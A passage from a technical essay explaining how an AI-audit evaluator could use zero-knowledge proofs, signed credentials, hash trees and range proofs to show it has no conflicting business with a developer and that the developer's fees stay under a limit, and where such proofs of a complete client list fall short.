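4. **The evaluator disguises the signature.** It picks random numbers r and s and computes A′ = rsA, B′ = sB and T = rB′ − eA′. If the signature is genuine, T = xA′, which the verifier can test with the pairing and X. The random numbers stop the verifier from recognising the original signature.
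5. **The evaluator shows some values and hides the rest.** It reveals its name and the year. It then proves in zero knowledge that it knows three further values, along with e, r and s, that fit the equations above. The Fiat-Shamir technique turns this proof into a file that anyone can check.

The signature is 80 bytes long regardless of how many values it covers. The proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden value. A ledger of 200 payments, each with a hidden payer, contract, date and amount, would have 800 hidden values, so its proof would take about 26 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The proof's length would also reveal the number of payments. Looker and colleagues recommend padding every list to a common length to prevent this.

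So far, the verifier knows only that the accountant signed something in the three hidden places. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) describes an extension that lets the holder mark each value as disclosed, hidden or committed. For a committed value, the proof includes a fresh commitment, and the holder can attach further proofs about the committed number. Bormann specifies proofs that a hidden number lies in a range and proofs of equality. If the accountant also signed D's share of income as a number, say 1,420 for 14.2%, a range proof on that value would show that the share was below the limit.

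Bormann does not specify a proof that a hidden name is absent from a list, though Looker and colleagues say BBS can be combined with such a proof.

An evaluator needs only part of what anonymous credentials offer. Much of the research concerns hiding the holder's identity so that shops or websites can't track people between visits. An evaluator wants everyone to know that the proof is its own, so it can ignore several of the dangers that Looker and colleagues describe, such as an issuer that tracks its customers by giving each of them a different key.

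The evaluator has to tie each proof to a particular audit, or it could reuse an old proof. BBS has a field for this, the presentation header, which the holder sets when making the proof. For a public proof, the header could contain D's name, the audit's reference number and the date.

A large quantum computer could work out the accountant's secret key and forge its BBS signatures. The hidden values would stay hidden, however, so an evaluator that published a proof in 2027 would not be exposing its clients decades later. CADE Project's *W3C publishes first draft of quantum-resistant cryptosuites for verifiable credentials* reported that work on replacement signatures reached a first public draft on 16 June 2026.

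### Proofs over ordinary signatures

BBS works only if the issuer adopts it, and few accountants or banks will install new signing software for one client. Most digital signatures today use older schemes, such as RSA and ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm). A newer approach lets the issuer keep using these schemes.

The holder proves in zero knowledge that it ran the ordinary signature check successfully on a hidden document. The same proof can also cover statements about the document's contents. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* credits recent work at Google (for ECDSA) and Microsoft (for ECDSA and RSA) with making this practical. The Google researchers, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, reported in 2024 that a phone could produce such a proof for a standard digital identity document in about 1.2 seconds. Google began adding the technique to its Wallet app in 2025 so that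 people could prove their age.

This seems the better route for a first trial with evaluators. An accountant who already signs reports electronically could sign a ledger with the same key. The longer the signed document, the more work it takes to make the proof, because the proof has to cover every step of hashing the document. To keep it short, the accountant could check the ledger against a commitment and sign only the commitment.

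### Standards and wallets at the end of 2026

The general format for credentials is a finished standard, but the BBS parts are not. W3C (2026) published a new version of its BBS format on 7 April as a Candidate Recommendation Draft, a late but not final stage. In January, the people working on it were planning how to finish, and W3C's *CCG Data Integrity* minutes (2026) list the lack of dedicated editors as a major impediment.

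The signature scheme's specification at the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026), reached revision 10 on 8 January. The IRTF is the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The specification is meant to be informational, so it would not become an internet standard even when complete. Bormann's extension, dated 30 June, is an individual proposal with no formal standing yet.

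Formats with fewer features are more mature. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) compares the W3C format with two others: mdoc, from the international standard for mobile driving licences, and SD-JWT VC, which was still an IETF draft in June. An mdoc issuer uses ECDSA or a similar signature scheme. In both mdoc and SD-JWT VC, the issuer signs a separate hash of each value, so the holder can choose which values to reveal. The holder needs an added zero-knowledge proof to show that a withheld number is below a limit.

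The largest planned deployment is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for storing official credentials. The law behind it encourages member states to include zero-knowledge proofs, but only in its non-binding introductory recitals. Every member state was supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three had done so. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still writing the certification requirements.

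Nearly all of this is for individuals. The Latvian wallet will let businesses identify themselves, but the documents Daily Baltic listed are identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. Bormann's sample credential contains a woman's address and date of birth. The main privacy worry also concerns individuals. Digital rights groups told Euronews (2026), in *One wallet, 27 systems*, that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. An accountant who wanted to sign an evaluator's ledger would have to agree with the regulator on the fields and their meanings.

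Firms may also get a wallet, since the European Commission proposed European Business Wallets on 19 November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026) would open them to anyone carrying on an economic activity, whatever their legal form or source of funds. That would probably include a nonprofit evaluator that sells its services. Trusted entities would issue electronic statements about a firm's identity, attributes and roles. The firm could also authorise several employees to act for it through the wallet, which an evaluator would need because a credential tied to one employee's phone is of little use when that employee leaves.

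The member states agreed their position on 9 June 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities* said that firms would be able to store and share verified licences, permits and certificates. An accreditation would fit easily into such a wallet, while a revenue ledger would be a more ambitious use. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in late October, according to BILL's automated legislative tracker, *Establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026).

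### Using a bank's records without its help

A bank may refuse to sign anything. The evaluator can still log in to the bank's website and see its payments, and its browser can use TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, to check that the page is genuine. But TLS doesn't produce evidence that the evaluator can show to anyone else. After the opening exchange, the bank and the browser authenticate their messages with keys they both hold, so the evaluator could write a false page and authenticate it with those keys.

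DECO, a protocol that Fan Zhang, Deepak Maram and colleagues at Cornell University introduced in 2019, solves this by splitting the browser's keys between two parties, for example the evaluator and a regulator. They jointly open the connection to the bank, and each holds only a share of the key that authenticates messages. The bank sees an ordinary login and needs no new software. The evaluator commits to the bank's reply before the regulator hands over its share of the key, so it can't substitute a forged reply once it has the whole key. It can then prove a statement about the reply in zero knowledge, without showing the regulator the payments.

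TLSNotary, an open-source project that began in 2013, works on a similar principle. Its second party can act as a notary and sign a record of the session without seeing the private parts. The evaluator can later use that record to convince others.

Both systems work only if the bank's website shows true information and the second party doesn't collude with the evaluator, since an evaluator that had the whole key early could forge any page. Members of the public can't take part in the session, so they have to trust the notary. In effect, the notary is another issuer, although it vouches only that the data came from the bank's website.

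The proof must also identify where on the page each figure appears. Many banks let customers name their accounts, and an evaluator could name one "Total received from D: $0". A proof that this text appeared on a genuine bank page would be valid but would reveal nothing about payments from D. Even a well-designed proof covers only the accounts that the evaluator chose to open, and the page won't show which contract a payment was for. Session proofs are therefore a useful check on an accountant's ledger but a poor replacement for it. A bank's terms of use may also forbid customers from sharing access this way, even though the second party never learns the password.

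### When a signed fact lapses

An accountant who finds a mistake in a ledger they signed needs a way to withdraw their signature, because they can't recall every copy. If an accountant had signed the revenue figure that LACE Financial misstated to the SEC, the signature would still have passed every mathematical check.

The simplest protection is an expiry date. An accreditation body could issue credentials that last three months and decline to renew them if an evaluator loses its standing. Bormann's format lets a holder prove that a credential is still valid without showing its expiry date, since an unusual date might identify a person. An evaluator doesn't need that privacy, so it can show the date.

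One of W3C's seven standards from 2025 covers status lists, which let an issuer revoke a credential before it expires. The issuer publishes a long row of bits, one for each credential, and changes a credential's bit from 0 to 1 to revoke it. Each credential includes its position in the row so that a verifier can look up its bit. This would suit evaluators well, because a regulator who reads a proof a year after publication can check the bit again without asking the evaluator for anything.

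Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed a more private method in 2002. It uses an accumulator, a short value that represents a whole set, and lets the holder prove that its credential is still valid without revealing which credential it is. Looker and colleagues describe a related option for BBS, in which the holder proves that a hidden serial number is not on the list of revoked ones. These methods protect individuals from tracking, but each proof covers only the list as it stood on the day the proof was made. If the serial number stays hidden, a later reader can't check it against a newer list, so the evaluator has to make another proof.

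An evaluator could sell its shares in D on 30 March, get a "no holdings" statement from its broker on 31 March and buy the shares back on 1 April. No revocation system would catch this, because the broker made no mistake and has nothing to revoke. The broker should instead certify that the account held no shares in D at any time during the audit. It can sign this only after the audit ends, so a regulator that wants assurance before then will need one statement at the start and another at the end.

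### What the signers learn

An accountant has to read the ledger before responsibly signing it, so the client list is hidden from the public, D and D's competitors, but not from the signer. If the signer is the evaluator's existing accountant or bank, this reveals little new information, because it already sees the payments. A regulator that insisted on a new signer would add another firm that could leak the list and might also have D as a client. The evaluator would also have to check that its confidentiality agreements allowed it to show each contract to the signer.

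*Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) describes a version of BBS in which the issuer signs values it does not know. This is useful for including a secret key in a credential, but an accountant who signs a ledger without seeing it has not checked it, so the signature would give no more assurance than the evaluator's own statement.

A simpler alternative to the whole construction is for an accountant who has read the ledger to sign one sentence: "D paid this evaluator only under the audit contract, and supplied less than 15% of its income." Bormann's sample credential does something similar for age. As well as a date of birth, it states whether the holder is over 18, 21 and 65, so a shop can check one of these answers without any special proof. If an evaluator has one developer to audit and one accountant who sees everything, the signed sentence takes less work, and outsiders have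 to trust the same accountant either way. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the evaluator wants to answer questions about several developers from one signed ledger without telling the accountant which ones, or when the facts come from a bank, a broker and an accountant, none of whom should see the others' records.

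## Proving that a developer is not on the list and that fees stay under a limit

An evaluator can make the proof once an accountant has signed its records. Suppose an evaluator called Tern audits D and has twelve other clients, all confidential. Last year Tern earned $8.0 million, of which D paid $0.96 million (12%) for the audit and the other clients paid $7.04 million. Tern wants to prove that D bought nothing from it except the audit, and that D's share of its income stayed within a 15% limit.

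Tern's accountant makes the client list from the ledger by noting who made each payment that does not fall under the audit contract, K. If D had also bought consulting, D would be on this list, so proving that D is absent proves that it bought nothing else. This assumes that the ledger leaves nobody out.

### Committing to the list

Names work poorly as list entries because one company can have several. If the ledger records a payment from "Google Inc.", Tern could truthfully prove that "Google LLC" is not on the list. Official codes avoid this problem. A common one is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial transactions. This example uses shorter, four-digit codes, and D's code is 4655. Every company in D's group has its own code, so Tern has to prove that each code is absent from the list.

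Plain hashes of the clients' codes wouldn't hide them, because only a few dozen companies are likely to hire an AI evaluator and a competitor could try all their codes. Even if any company in the world might be a client, a laptop could hash millions of codes in a few seconds.

Hashing all twelve codes together isn't much safer. There are about 5.6 billion ways to choose twelve clients from forty likely ones, and a fast graphics card could try them all in seconds.

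Tern therefore has to add a long random number to each code before hashing it, which cryptographers call blinding. Liu and Green (2025) use the same technique in *zk-agreements* for confidential contracts, such as rental deposit agreements. They hash a digest of the signed contract together with a secret value, then add the result to a public record. Tern should use a different random number for each client so that it can reveal one entry, for example to a court, without weakening the protection of the others.

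### A sorted hash tree

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, turns the whole list into one 32-byte commitment. Tern builds the tree as follows.

1. It sorts the twelve codes from lowest to highest.
2. It adds four dummy codes to bring the list to sixteen: 0000 at the start, and 9997, 9998 and 9999 at the end. No real company has these codes.
3. It hashes each code with its own random number. The results are the tree's sixteen leaves.
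4. It hashes the leaves in pairs to get eight values, then hashes those in pairs to get four, then two, then one. The last value is the root, which Tern's accountant signs.

To prove that a code is on the list, Tern reveals the code, its random number and four other hashes, one from each level of the tree. The verifier uses them to recompute the root. If the result matches the signed root, the code was on the list. The four hashes take up 128 bytes.

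Proving that a code is absent relies on the leaves being sorted. Suppose the seventh leaf holds 4078 and the eighth holds 5262. D's code, 4655, would have to come between them. Tern reveals both leaves, and the verifier checks that they belong to the tree, that they are next to each other and that 4078 < 4655 < 5262. Nothing can come between two neighbouring entries, so D isn't on the list. The dummy codes ensure every real code has a neighbour on each side.

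Unfortunately, this reveals two of Tern's clients. If D had five affiliates whose codes belonged in different parts of the list, the six proofs could reveal all twelve clients.

A zero-knowledge proof solves this by hiding the neighbours. The verifier sees only the root and D's code. Tern proves that it knows two codes, a and b, with random numbers and tree paths, that meet these conditions:

- both paths lead to the signed root;
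- b comes immediately after a;
- a < 4655 < b.

Software turns these conditions into a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, and then proves that Tern has hidden values that satisfy it. The circuit computes ten hashes, one for each of the two leaves and four for each path.

An evaluator could cheat by building the tree out of order. If Tern put D's code in the twelfth leaf, 4078 and 5262 would still be neighbours and the proof would still pass. The usual definition of security doesn't cover this. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (2026), for example, calls a scheme sound if nobody can prove membership for an element outside an "honestly committed set". But Tern commits to its own list, and the verifier wants to check Tern's honesty. The accountant can prevent this kind of cheating by rebuilding the tree from the ledger before signing the root.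 Alternatively, Tern can prove in zero knowledge that all sixteen codes are in ascending order.

With only twelve clients, though, Tern doesn't need to sort the list. It can prove that it knows sixteen codes that produce the signed root and that none of them is 4655. This takes 31 hashes instead of ten, but it works with the codes in any order, and the same 31 hashes cover every company in D's group. Searching for neighbours is worthwhile for long lists. With 1,024 entries, it takes 22 hashes, while recomputing the whole tree takes 2,047.

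### Other ways to prove absence

In a sparse Merkle tree, every possible code has its own leaf, and nearly all the leaves are empty. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes an identity system that uses one. Tern would prove that D is absent by opening D's leaf and showing that it is empty, so it would need neither neighbours nor sorting. The tree can have 2<sup>256</sup> leaves because software stores only the branches that contain something. But an observer can see how far down D's path the tree becomes empty. With twelve clients, this usually happens about four or five levels below the root, and with a thousand, about ten or eleven. The path therefore reveals the approximate number of clients unless Tern hides it in a zero-knowledge proof.

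Accumulators, which some credential systems use to track revoked credentials, can also prove that a developer is not on the client list. *Distributed Security* (2026) explains that their membership proofs stay the same size however long the list is. The best-known kind uses the same mathematics as RSA signatures. Each client is assigned a prime number, and the published value is A = g<sup>u</sup> mod N, where u is the product of the clients' primes, g is a public number and N is the product of two large secret primes.

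Suppose there are three clients with the primes 3, 5 and 7, so that u = 105, and that D's prime is 11. Because 11 doesn't divide 105, some multiple of 105 and some multiple of 11 add up to 1, such as 2 × 105 − 19 × 11 = 1. The evaluator sends the number 2 and the value B = g<sup>−19</sup>, and the verifier checks that A<sup>2</sup> × B<sup>11</sup> = g. If D's prime were 5, any sum of multiples of 105 and 5 would be a multiple of 5, so it couldn't equal 1.

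This is elegant but a poor fit for Tern. Anyone who knows the two secret primes behind N can forge proofs, so someone trustworthy has to generate N and then destroy the primes. A competitor could also guess likely client lists and compute A for each, unless Tern included a secret extra prime. The constant size doesn't help with a short list either, because one value modulo a typical N takes 384 bytes, more than two paths in Tern's tree.

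The most private option, which Micali, Rabin and Kilian described in *Zero-Knowledge Sets* (2003), hides even the length of the list. They noted that the obvious method, proving that D differs from each hidden entry in turn, reveals an upper limit on the number of entries because the proof grows with the list. They wanted to prevent an observer from deducing "even a ridiculously large upper bound".

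Their solution resembles a sparse tree with two kinds of commitment that look alike. The prover uses ordinary commitments, which it can open in only one way, on branches that lead to a real entry. It uses a fake commitment, which it can open to any value, at the edge of each empty region. When someone asks about an absent company, the prover builds a new empty branch down to that company's leaf and opens the fake commitment to match. The verifier always receives a path of the same length, regardless of how many entries are on the list.

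Checking a proof of absence takes at most 2k hashes and 2k exponentiations, where k sets the level of security. If k is 256 and an exponentiation takes a tenth of a millisecond, the check takes about 50 milliseconds. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) proposed the same approach for text searches because an ordinary Merkle tree doesn't directly support zero-knowledge proofs of absence.

The scheme by Micali and colleagues guarantees that nobody can prove a company both present and absent. But an evaluator could put a fake commitment at the root. It could then prove any company absent and none present, as if its list were empty. In many databases someone would soon notice, because users also ask for entries that exist. Nobody asks Tern to prove that a company is a client, so the accountant would have to check how Tern built the tree, which is harder than checking an ordinary tree.

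An ordinary hash tree with more padding seems better for an evaluator. If every evaluator padded its list to 1,024 entries, observers would learn only that each had at most about a thousand clients.

### Commitments that can be added

The limit on fees needs a different kind of commitment, because hashes don't support arithmetic. Nobody can work out anything about the ratio of D's fee to Tern's total income from the hashes of the two amounts.

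Torben Pedersen published a suitable commitment scheme in the early 1990s. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, chosen so that nobody knows a number x for which Q = xP. To commit to an amount v, Tern picks a random number r and publishes C = vP + rQ.

The commitment hides v completely. For every possible amount, some value of r would give the same C, so even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't tell which amount Tern had used. The commitment also binds Tern to v. If Tern could open C both as v with r and as v′ with r′, then vP + rQ would equal v′P + r′Q, and Tern could solve for x = (v − v′)/(r′ − r), which is supposed to be impossible in practice.

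Anyone can add two of these commitments without opening them. Suppose D paid for the audit in two instalments, $600,000 and $360,000:

(600,000P + r<sub>1</sub>Q) + (360,000P + r<sub>2</sub>Q) = 960,000P + (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>)Q

The result is a commitment to $960,000, and the person adding the commitments learns neither amount. They can also multiply a commitment by a public whole number, since that is repeated addition.

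*zkLedger* (Narula, Vasquez and Virza, 2018) describes an auditing system built on this property. Banks record their transfers in a shared table with a row for each transfer and a column for each bank. Every cell holds a Pedersen commitment, and banks that took no part in a transfer get a commitment to zero, which looks like any other. An auditor can add up a bank's column and ask the bank to prove the total. On a ledger of 100,000 transfers, answering the simplest questions took less than 10 milliseconds.

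Tern could use this idea to connect its client list to its total income. It would publish a commitment to each client's payments, padded with commitments to zero. Anyone could add these commitments to the commitment for D's fee and check that the result matched the commitment to $8.0 million. Tern then couldn't make D's share look smaller by inflating the total beyond what its clients paid.

### Turning the limit into one number

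Let f be D's fee and T Tern's total income. The rule is that f/T must be at most 15%. Pedersen commitments can't be divided, but multiplying both sides by 100T gives the same rule without division:

15T − 100f ≥ 0

In millions of dollars, Tern's figures give 15 × 8.0 − 100 × 0.96 = 120 − 96 = 24. The result is positive, so Tern is within the limit. If the limit were 10%, the result would be 80 − 96 = −16, and Tern would be over the limit.

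The verifier can compute a commitment to this number without knowing f or T, by calculating 15C<sub>T</sub> − 100C<sub>f</sub> from the signed commitments. Tern knows the random number inside the result, because it is 15 times the one in C<sub>T</sub> minus 100 times the one in C<sub>f</sub>, so it could open the commitment and reveal the 24 million. It should instead prove only that the committed number isn't negative, because anyone who already knew Tern's income, perhaps from its published accounts, could use the exact figure to calculate D's fee.

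The original zkLedger could answer questions about ratios, but Narula and colleagues noted that the auditor would also learn other information, including each bank's totals. Eloul, Satsangi and colleagues (2025) removed that leak in *Private, Auditable, and Distributed Ledger for Financial Institutes*. Their system, developed at JPMorgan Chase, lets a bank prove that one asset makes up less than a set fraction of its holdings without revealing either figure. The bank multiplies the two commitments by whole numbers, subtracts one from the other and proves that the result isn't negative. Tern needs this same 688-byte proof, with D's fee in place of the asset and Tern's income in place of the total holdings.

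The formula depends on how the limit is worded. "At most 15%" allows a share of exactly 15%, so the result can be zero. The SEC's rule for rating agencies excludes a client that supplies "10% or more", so the result has to be at least 1. The verifier can enforce this by subtracting 1 before checking the sign.

### Proving that a hidden number is not negative

Negative numbers cause trouble because the arithmetic inside a commitment starts again from zero when it reaches a very large number q, usually about 2<sup>252</sup> or 2<sup>256</sup>, much as the hours on a clock start again after twelve. A commitment to −16 million is therefore the same as a commitment to q − 16 million, which looks like an enormous positive number. Narula and colleagues point out that without a check on the size of the amounts, a bank could use this to create money unnoticed.

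A range proof prevents this by showing that a hidden number lies between 0 and a fixed maximum far below q. The simplest kind uses the number's binary digits. For example, 24 (again in millions) is 11000 in binary, or 16 + 8.

1. Tern makes a separate commitment to each of the five digits.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that each commitment contains either 0 or 1, without showing which.
3. The verifier multiplies the five commitments by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adds the results.
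4. The verifier checks that the sum equals the commitment it calculated from C<sub>T</sub> and C<sub>f</sub>. (Tern chooses the random numbers for the digits so that they also add up correctly.)

Five binary digits can represent any number from 0 to 31, but not −16 or q − 16. Under a 10% limit, Tern would have no digits to commit to, so it couldn't make a valid proof without breaking the commitment scheme. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) puts the best known attack on one widely used curve at about 2<sup>126</sup> operations.

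A real proof would represent amounts in dollars using 32 bits, which is enough for an evaluator with up to about $286 million in income under a 15% limit. A consulting firm of Accenture's size would need 64 bits.

Proving each digit separately makes the proof long. In 2018, Benedikt Bünz, Jonathan Bootle, Dan Boneh and colleagues published Bulletproofs, a method that makes it much shorter. It combines all the conditions on the digits into a single equation, in which the products of matching entries in two lists of numbers add up to a certain total. In each round, the prover uses a random challenge to combine the two halves of each list into one list half as long, and sends two curve points so that the verifier can follow. The rounds continue until each list has one entry.

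For 32 digits, this takes five rounds and therefore ten points. The proof also contains nine other values. Each of the nineteen items takes 32 bytes, for a total of 608 bytes. Doubling the number of digits adds only one round, or 64 bytes. A successor, Bulletproofs+, reduces a 64-digit proof from 672 bytes to 576.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built both kinds of range proof for a similar purpose. In the main example, an AI agent that places share orders must prove that a client's order is below a $10 million cap without revealing its size. With 32 digits, the digit-by-digit proof took 28.3 kilobytes and the Bulletproof took 608 bytes. When the order was $12.5 million, the software did not produce a proof. Gopalakrishna also tried to forge one of the digit proofs with 2,000 randomised attempts, all of which failed. This is a useful test of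 the software, but a clever attacker wouldn't guess at random, so the security of the method rests on mathematical arguments.

Checking 15T − 100f alone isn't enough if nobody trustworthy has seen f and T. Tern could commit to a fee of −$1 million, which would make the result positive. This can't happen if the accountant signed the two figures after reading the ledger. Otherwise, Tern also needs range proofs for f and T. Gopalakrishna's system similarly proves that neither the order nor the cap minus the order is negative.

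A dishonest evaluator could also attach a valid range proof to the wrong number, which Ramanan and colleagues call a substitution attack. In their example, a system accepts only numbers from 0 to 255, and a cheat encrypts 100,000 but attaches a valid proof about 34. Under a 10% limit, Tern could try this with a new commitment to 24 million. The attack fails if the verifier calculates 15C<sub>T</sub> − 100C<sub>f</sub> (or the version for the limit that applies) from the signed commitments and accepts only a proof about that value.

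The attack is harder to prevent when the commitment and the proof use different kinds of arithmetic, which often happens when developers combine software from several projects. Ramanan and colleagues had to design a special link between the two. Tern can avoid the problem by making its range proof on the same curve as its commitments. Its list proof can use different arithmetic because the root is public and both sides can check that it is the right one.

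### Size and speed

Several recent projects have measured how large these proofs are and how long they take. In *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions*, Yeoh, Boddu and colleagues (2026) replaced the elliptic curves in a zkLedger-style system with mathematics that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes proofs about a country's secret warhead inventory, which require far more computation than proofs about a client list.

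| Work | What each proof covers | Size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narula and colleagues | One amount up to about a trillion | 3,936 bytes | 4.7 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Gopalakrishna | One 32-digit number | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Gopalakrishna | Sixteen 64-digit numbers together | 928 bytes | 173 ms | 13.7 ms |
| Ramanan and colleagues | One encrypted number, with signature | 924 bytes | 2.2 ms | 1.2 ms |
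| Yeoh and colleagues | One asset, averaged over 1,024 in a transaction | 1.87 kilobytes | 4.27 ms | 0.37 ms |
| *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* | An update to a warhead inventory | 384 bytes | 33 minutes | 23 ms |

The times come from different computers, so small differences between rows mean little. Gopalakrishna used a single virtual processor, while Narula and colleagues used a machine with twelve cores.

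The list proof concerns hashes rather than the size of a number. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) describes a similar proof, in which bidders show that they have paid a deposit by proving they have an entry in a public hash tree, without revealing which one. Tern needs two paths through such a tree and a few comparisons. Doubling the number of entries on the list adds only one hash to each path, so the work grows slowly.

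Many systems for proving general statements like this one need a trusted setup. Before anyone can make a proof, somebody has to generate public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy the secrets. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements. Narula and colleagues rejected such systems for banks partly because there might be no institution that everyone would accept. They suggested that Russia, for example, might not trust the US Federal Reserve to run the setup. An evaluator can't run the setup for its own proofs. A regulator could, but then the public would have to trust it not to help an evaluator cheat.

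*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) compared three proof systems, Groth16, PLONK and Bulletproofs, on the same small geographic test. Groth16 had the shortest proofs, at 256 bytes, and took 0.29 seconds to make one, but it needs a new setup for every kind of statement. PLONK's proofs were 768 bytes long and took 0.22 seconds to check, and one setup serves every statement up to a certain size. Bulletproofs needed no setup, but its proof was 1,056 bytes long and took about 1.5 seconds to check. That is far longer than the millisecond in the table because Bulletproofs is much better suited to ranges than to general statements.

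Tern could therefore use Bulletproofs for the fee limit and PLONK for the client list. Range proofs for f, T and 15T − 100f would fit in one 800-byte Bulletproof, which is enough for four 64-digit numbers according to Gopalakrishna's figures. The list proof would add 768 bytes, and a BBS credential proof with two hidden values, f and T, would add about 336. The whole file would be about 2 kilobytes, and an ordinary laptop could probably make it in a few seconds.

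Computation is not a real obstacle at this scale. Tern makes one proof per audit, so even the 33 minutes that a warhead proof takes would be acceptable. A group with many subsidiaries would need more comparisons, and a firm with thousands of clients would need a deeper tree, but neither would make computation an obstacle.

Mistakes in the software are a greater worry. The Fiat-Shamir technique, which turns an interactive proof into a file, is secure only if the prover hashes the whole statement to produce the challenges. If the software leaves out part of it, such as the commitment itself, a dishonest prover may be able to choose that part afterwards to fit the challenge. In 2022, the security firm Trail of Bits reported this error in several published implementations of Bulletproofs and PLONK. An evaluator should use well-reviewed software and leave the design of new proofs to specialists.

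A more distant concern is that a large enough quantum computer would let a dishonest evaluator forge new proofs, as with BBS signatures, though it wouldn't reveal the amounts hidden in old commitments. Copying zkLedger in full would lose this protection, because each cell in its table also contains a token that lets the bank answer auditors' questions. Narula and colleagues acknowledge that someone who could break the underlying mathematics could recover the amount from the token and the commitment. Tern knows its own random numbers, so it doesn't need tokens and shouldn't publish any.

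### What the verifier checks

The file passes only if every check succeeds, so the order of the checks doesn't affect the result, but it is safer to run the proof software last. Someone who runs it first may see the word "valid" and stop there, although the proof might concern last year's income or the wrong company.

1. **Signatures.** The verifier confirms that the accountant's key is on the regulator's approved list, that the credential proof is genuine and that the accountant hasn't revoked the credential. Without this step, Tern could have made up all the figures.

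2. **Date.** The credential must cover the whole period in the rule and must not have expired. The proof must also include the reference number of this audit. Gopalakrishna's system issues a new random number for every request and rejects any proof that doesn't contain it, so nobody can reuse an old one. A regulator could do the same when it registers an audit.

3. **Identity of D.** The verifier compares the company codes in the proof with the regulator's current list of D's group. If the proof covers 4655 but omits the code of a subsidiary, it reveals nothing about payments from that subsidiary. The limit should also come from the regulator. Gopalakrishna requires a central team to sign every rule, because an agent that could set its own cap would choose a generous one. Each proof is tied to one version of the rule and fails if the rule changes.

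4. **Commitment.** The root of the client tree and the commitments to f and T must match the accountant's credential. The verifier then calculates 15C<sub>T</sub> − 100C<sub>f</sub> itself.

5. **Proof.** The verifier runs the list proof for every code in D's group, and the range proof on the commitment from step 4. Each gives a yes or a no.

With a 15% limit, Tern passes all five. If the regulator lowered the limit to 10%, the verifier would calculate the commitment 10C<sub>T</sub> − 100C<sub>f</sub> in step 4, and Tern's old range proof would no longer match it. Tern couldn't make a new proof, because the number inside that commitment is −16 million.

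## Proving that the client list is complete

Tern could pass all five checks while hiding a contract with D if it kept the contract out of the ledger the accountant uses. Tern therefore also has to show *completeness of the list*, meaning that the list leaves out no real client.

Cryptography alone can't reveal a contract missing from Tern's client list. But most contracts leave traces in records that Tern doesn't control, such as those held by its bank and by D, so a verifier can compare the list with those records.

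### Comparing the list with the accounts

Suppose one of Tern's twelve confidential clients is really D, which paid $0.4 million for consulting on top of the audit fee. D then accounts for $1.36 million, or 17%, of Tern's $8.0 million income, so Tern has broken both the fee limit and the ban on other business. Tern deletes the consulting contract from its list. The remaining entries, including the audit fee, add up to $7.6 million.

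If the total comes from Tern's audited accounts, the list is $0.4 million, or 5%, short. A verifier can detect this by subtracting the commitments to the listed payments from the commitment to total income. If the list is complete, the amounts cancel and leave only rQ, and Tern can prove that it knows r. The shortened list leaves 400,000P + rQ, so Tern can't produce that proof.

Checking the client list against total receipts works only if the list and the total come from separate sources. An accountant who took both from the same doctored ledger would find no gap, so the total should start from the bank's record of receipts.

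If Tern earns interest or receives grants, the list needs an entry for other income, and Tern could hide D's payment there by calling it a donation. The accountant therefore has to check who paid each item in that entry. Ordinary audits also tolerate small errors, often up to around 1% of revenue. That is $80,000 for Tern, so an auditor might overlook a $50,000 contract. Matching every receipt to an invoice would be safer, and it is not much work for a firm with thirteen clients.

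Several kinds of tie leave no gap, however carefully the accountant adds up. In the table, amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What happens | Total of the list | Total income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern deletes D's consulting contract from the list | 7.6 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| Tern adds D's consulting payment to another client's entry | 8.0 | 8.0 | None |
| D gives Tern computing credits or free model access | 8.0 | 8.0 | None |
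| D pays Tern's lead auditor for private advice | 8.0 | 8.0 | None |
| D pays a sister company of Tern's | 8.0 | 8.0 | None |
| An affiliate of D that is missing from the official list pays Tern | 8.0 | 8.0 | None |

The comparison finds only money that appears in one record but not the other. Computing credits may appear in neither, because no money changes hands. An accountant can estimate their value and add it to D's entry and to the total, but only if somebody tells the accountant about them. This is the most likely gap in practice, because developers already give evaluators free model use. Payments to staff go into personal accounts that Tern's accountant never sees. A payment from an affiliate of D appears in both records, but under a name that nobody connects with D.

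Narula and colleagues achieved a stronger kind of completeness for banks with zkLedger. Every transfer fills a cell in every bank's column, so a bank can't leave a transfer out. But this guarantee holds only for assets that exist solely on the ledger. It wouldn't cover the dollars that Tern's clients pay through ordinary banks, or computing credits, which a developer can create whenever it likes.

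### Letting clients check their own entries

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem. An exchange holds coins for its customers and may want to hide that it owes them more than it has. Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, lost more than $450 million of its customers' assets and went bankrupt. In a *proof of liabilities*, an exchange commits to the total it owes, and each customer can check that the total includes their own balance.

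The first such scheme, by the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell, revealed the exchange's total liabilities and some information about other customers' balances. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) removed both leaks with a five-step protocol.

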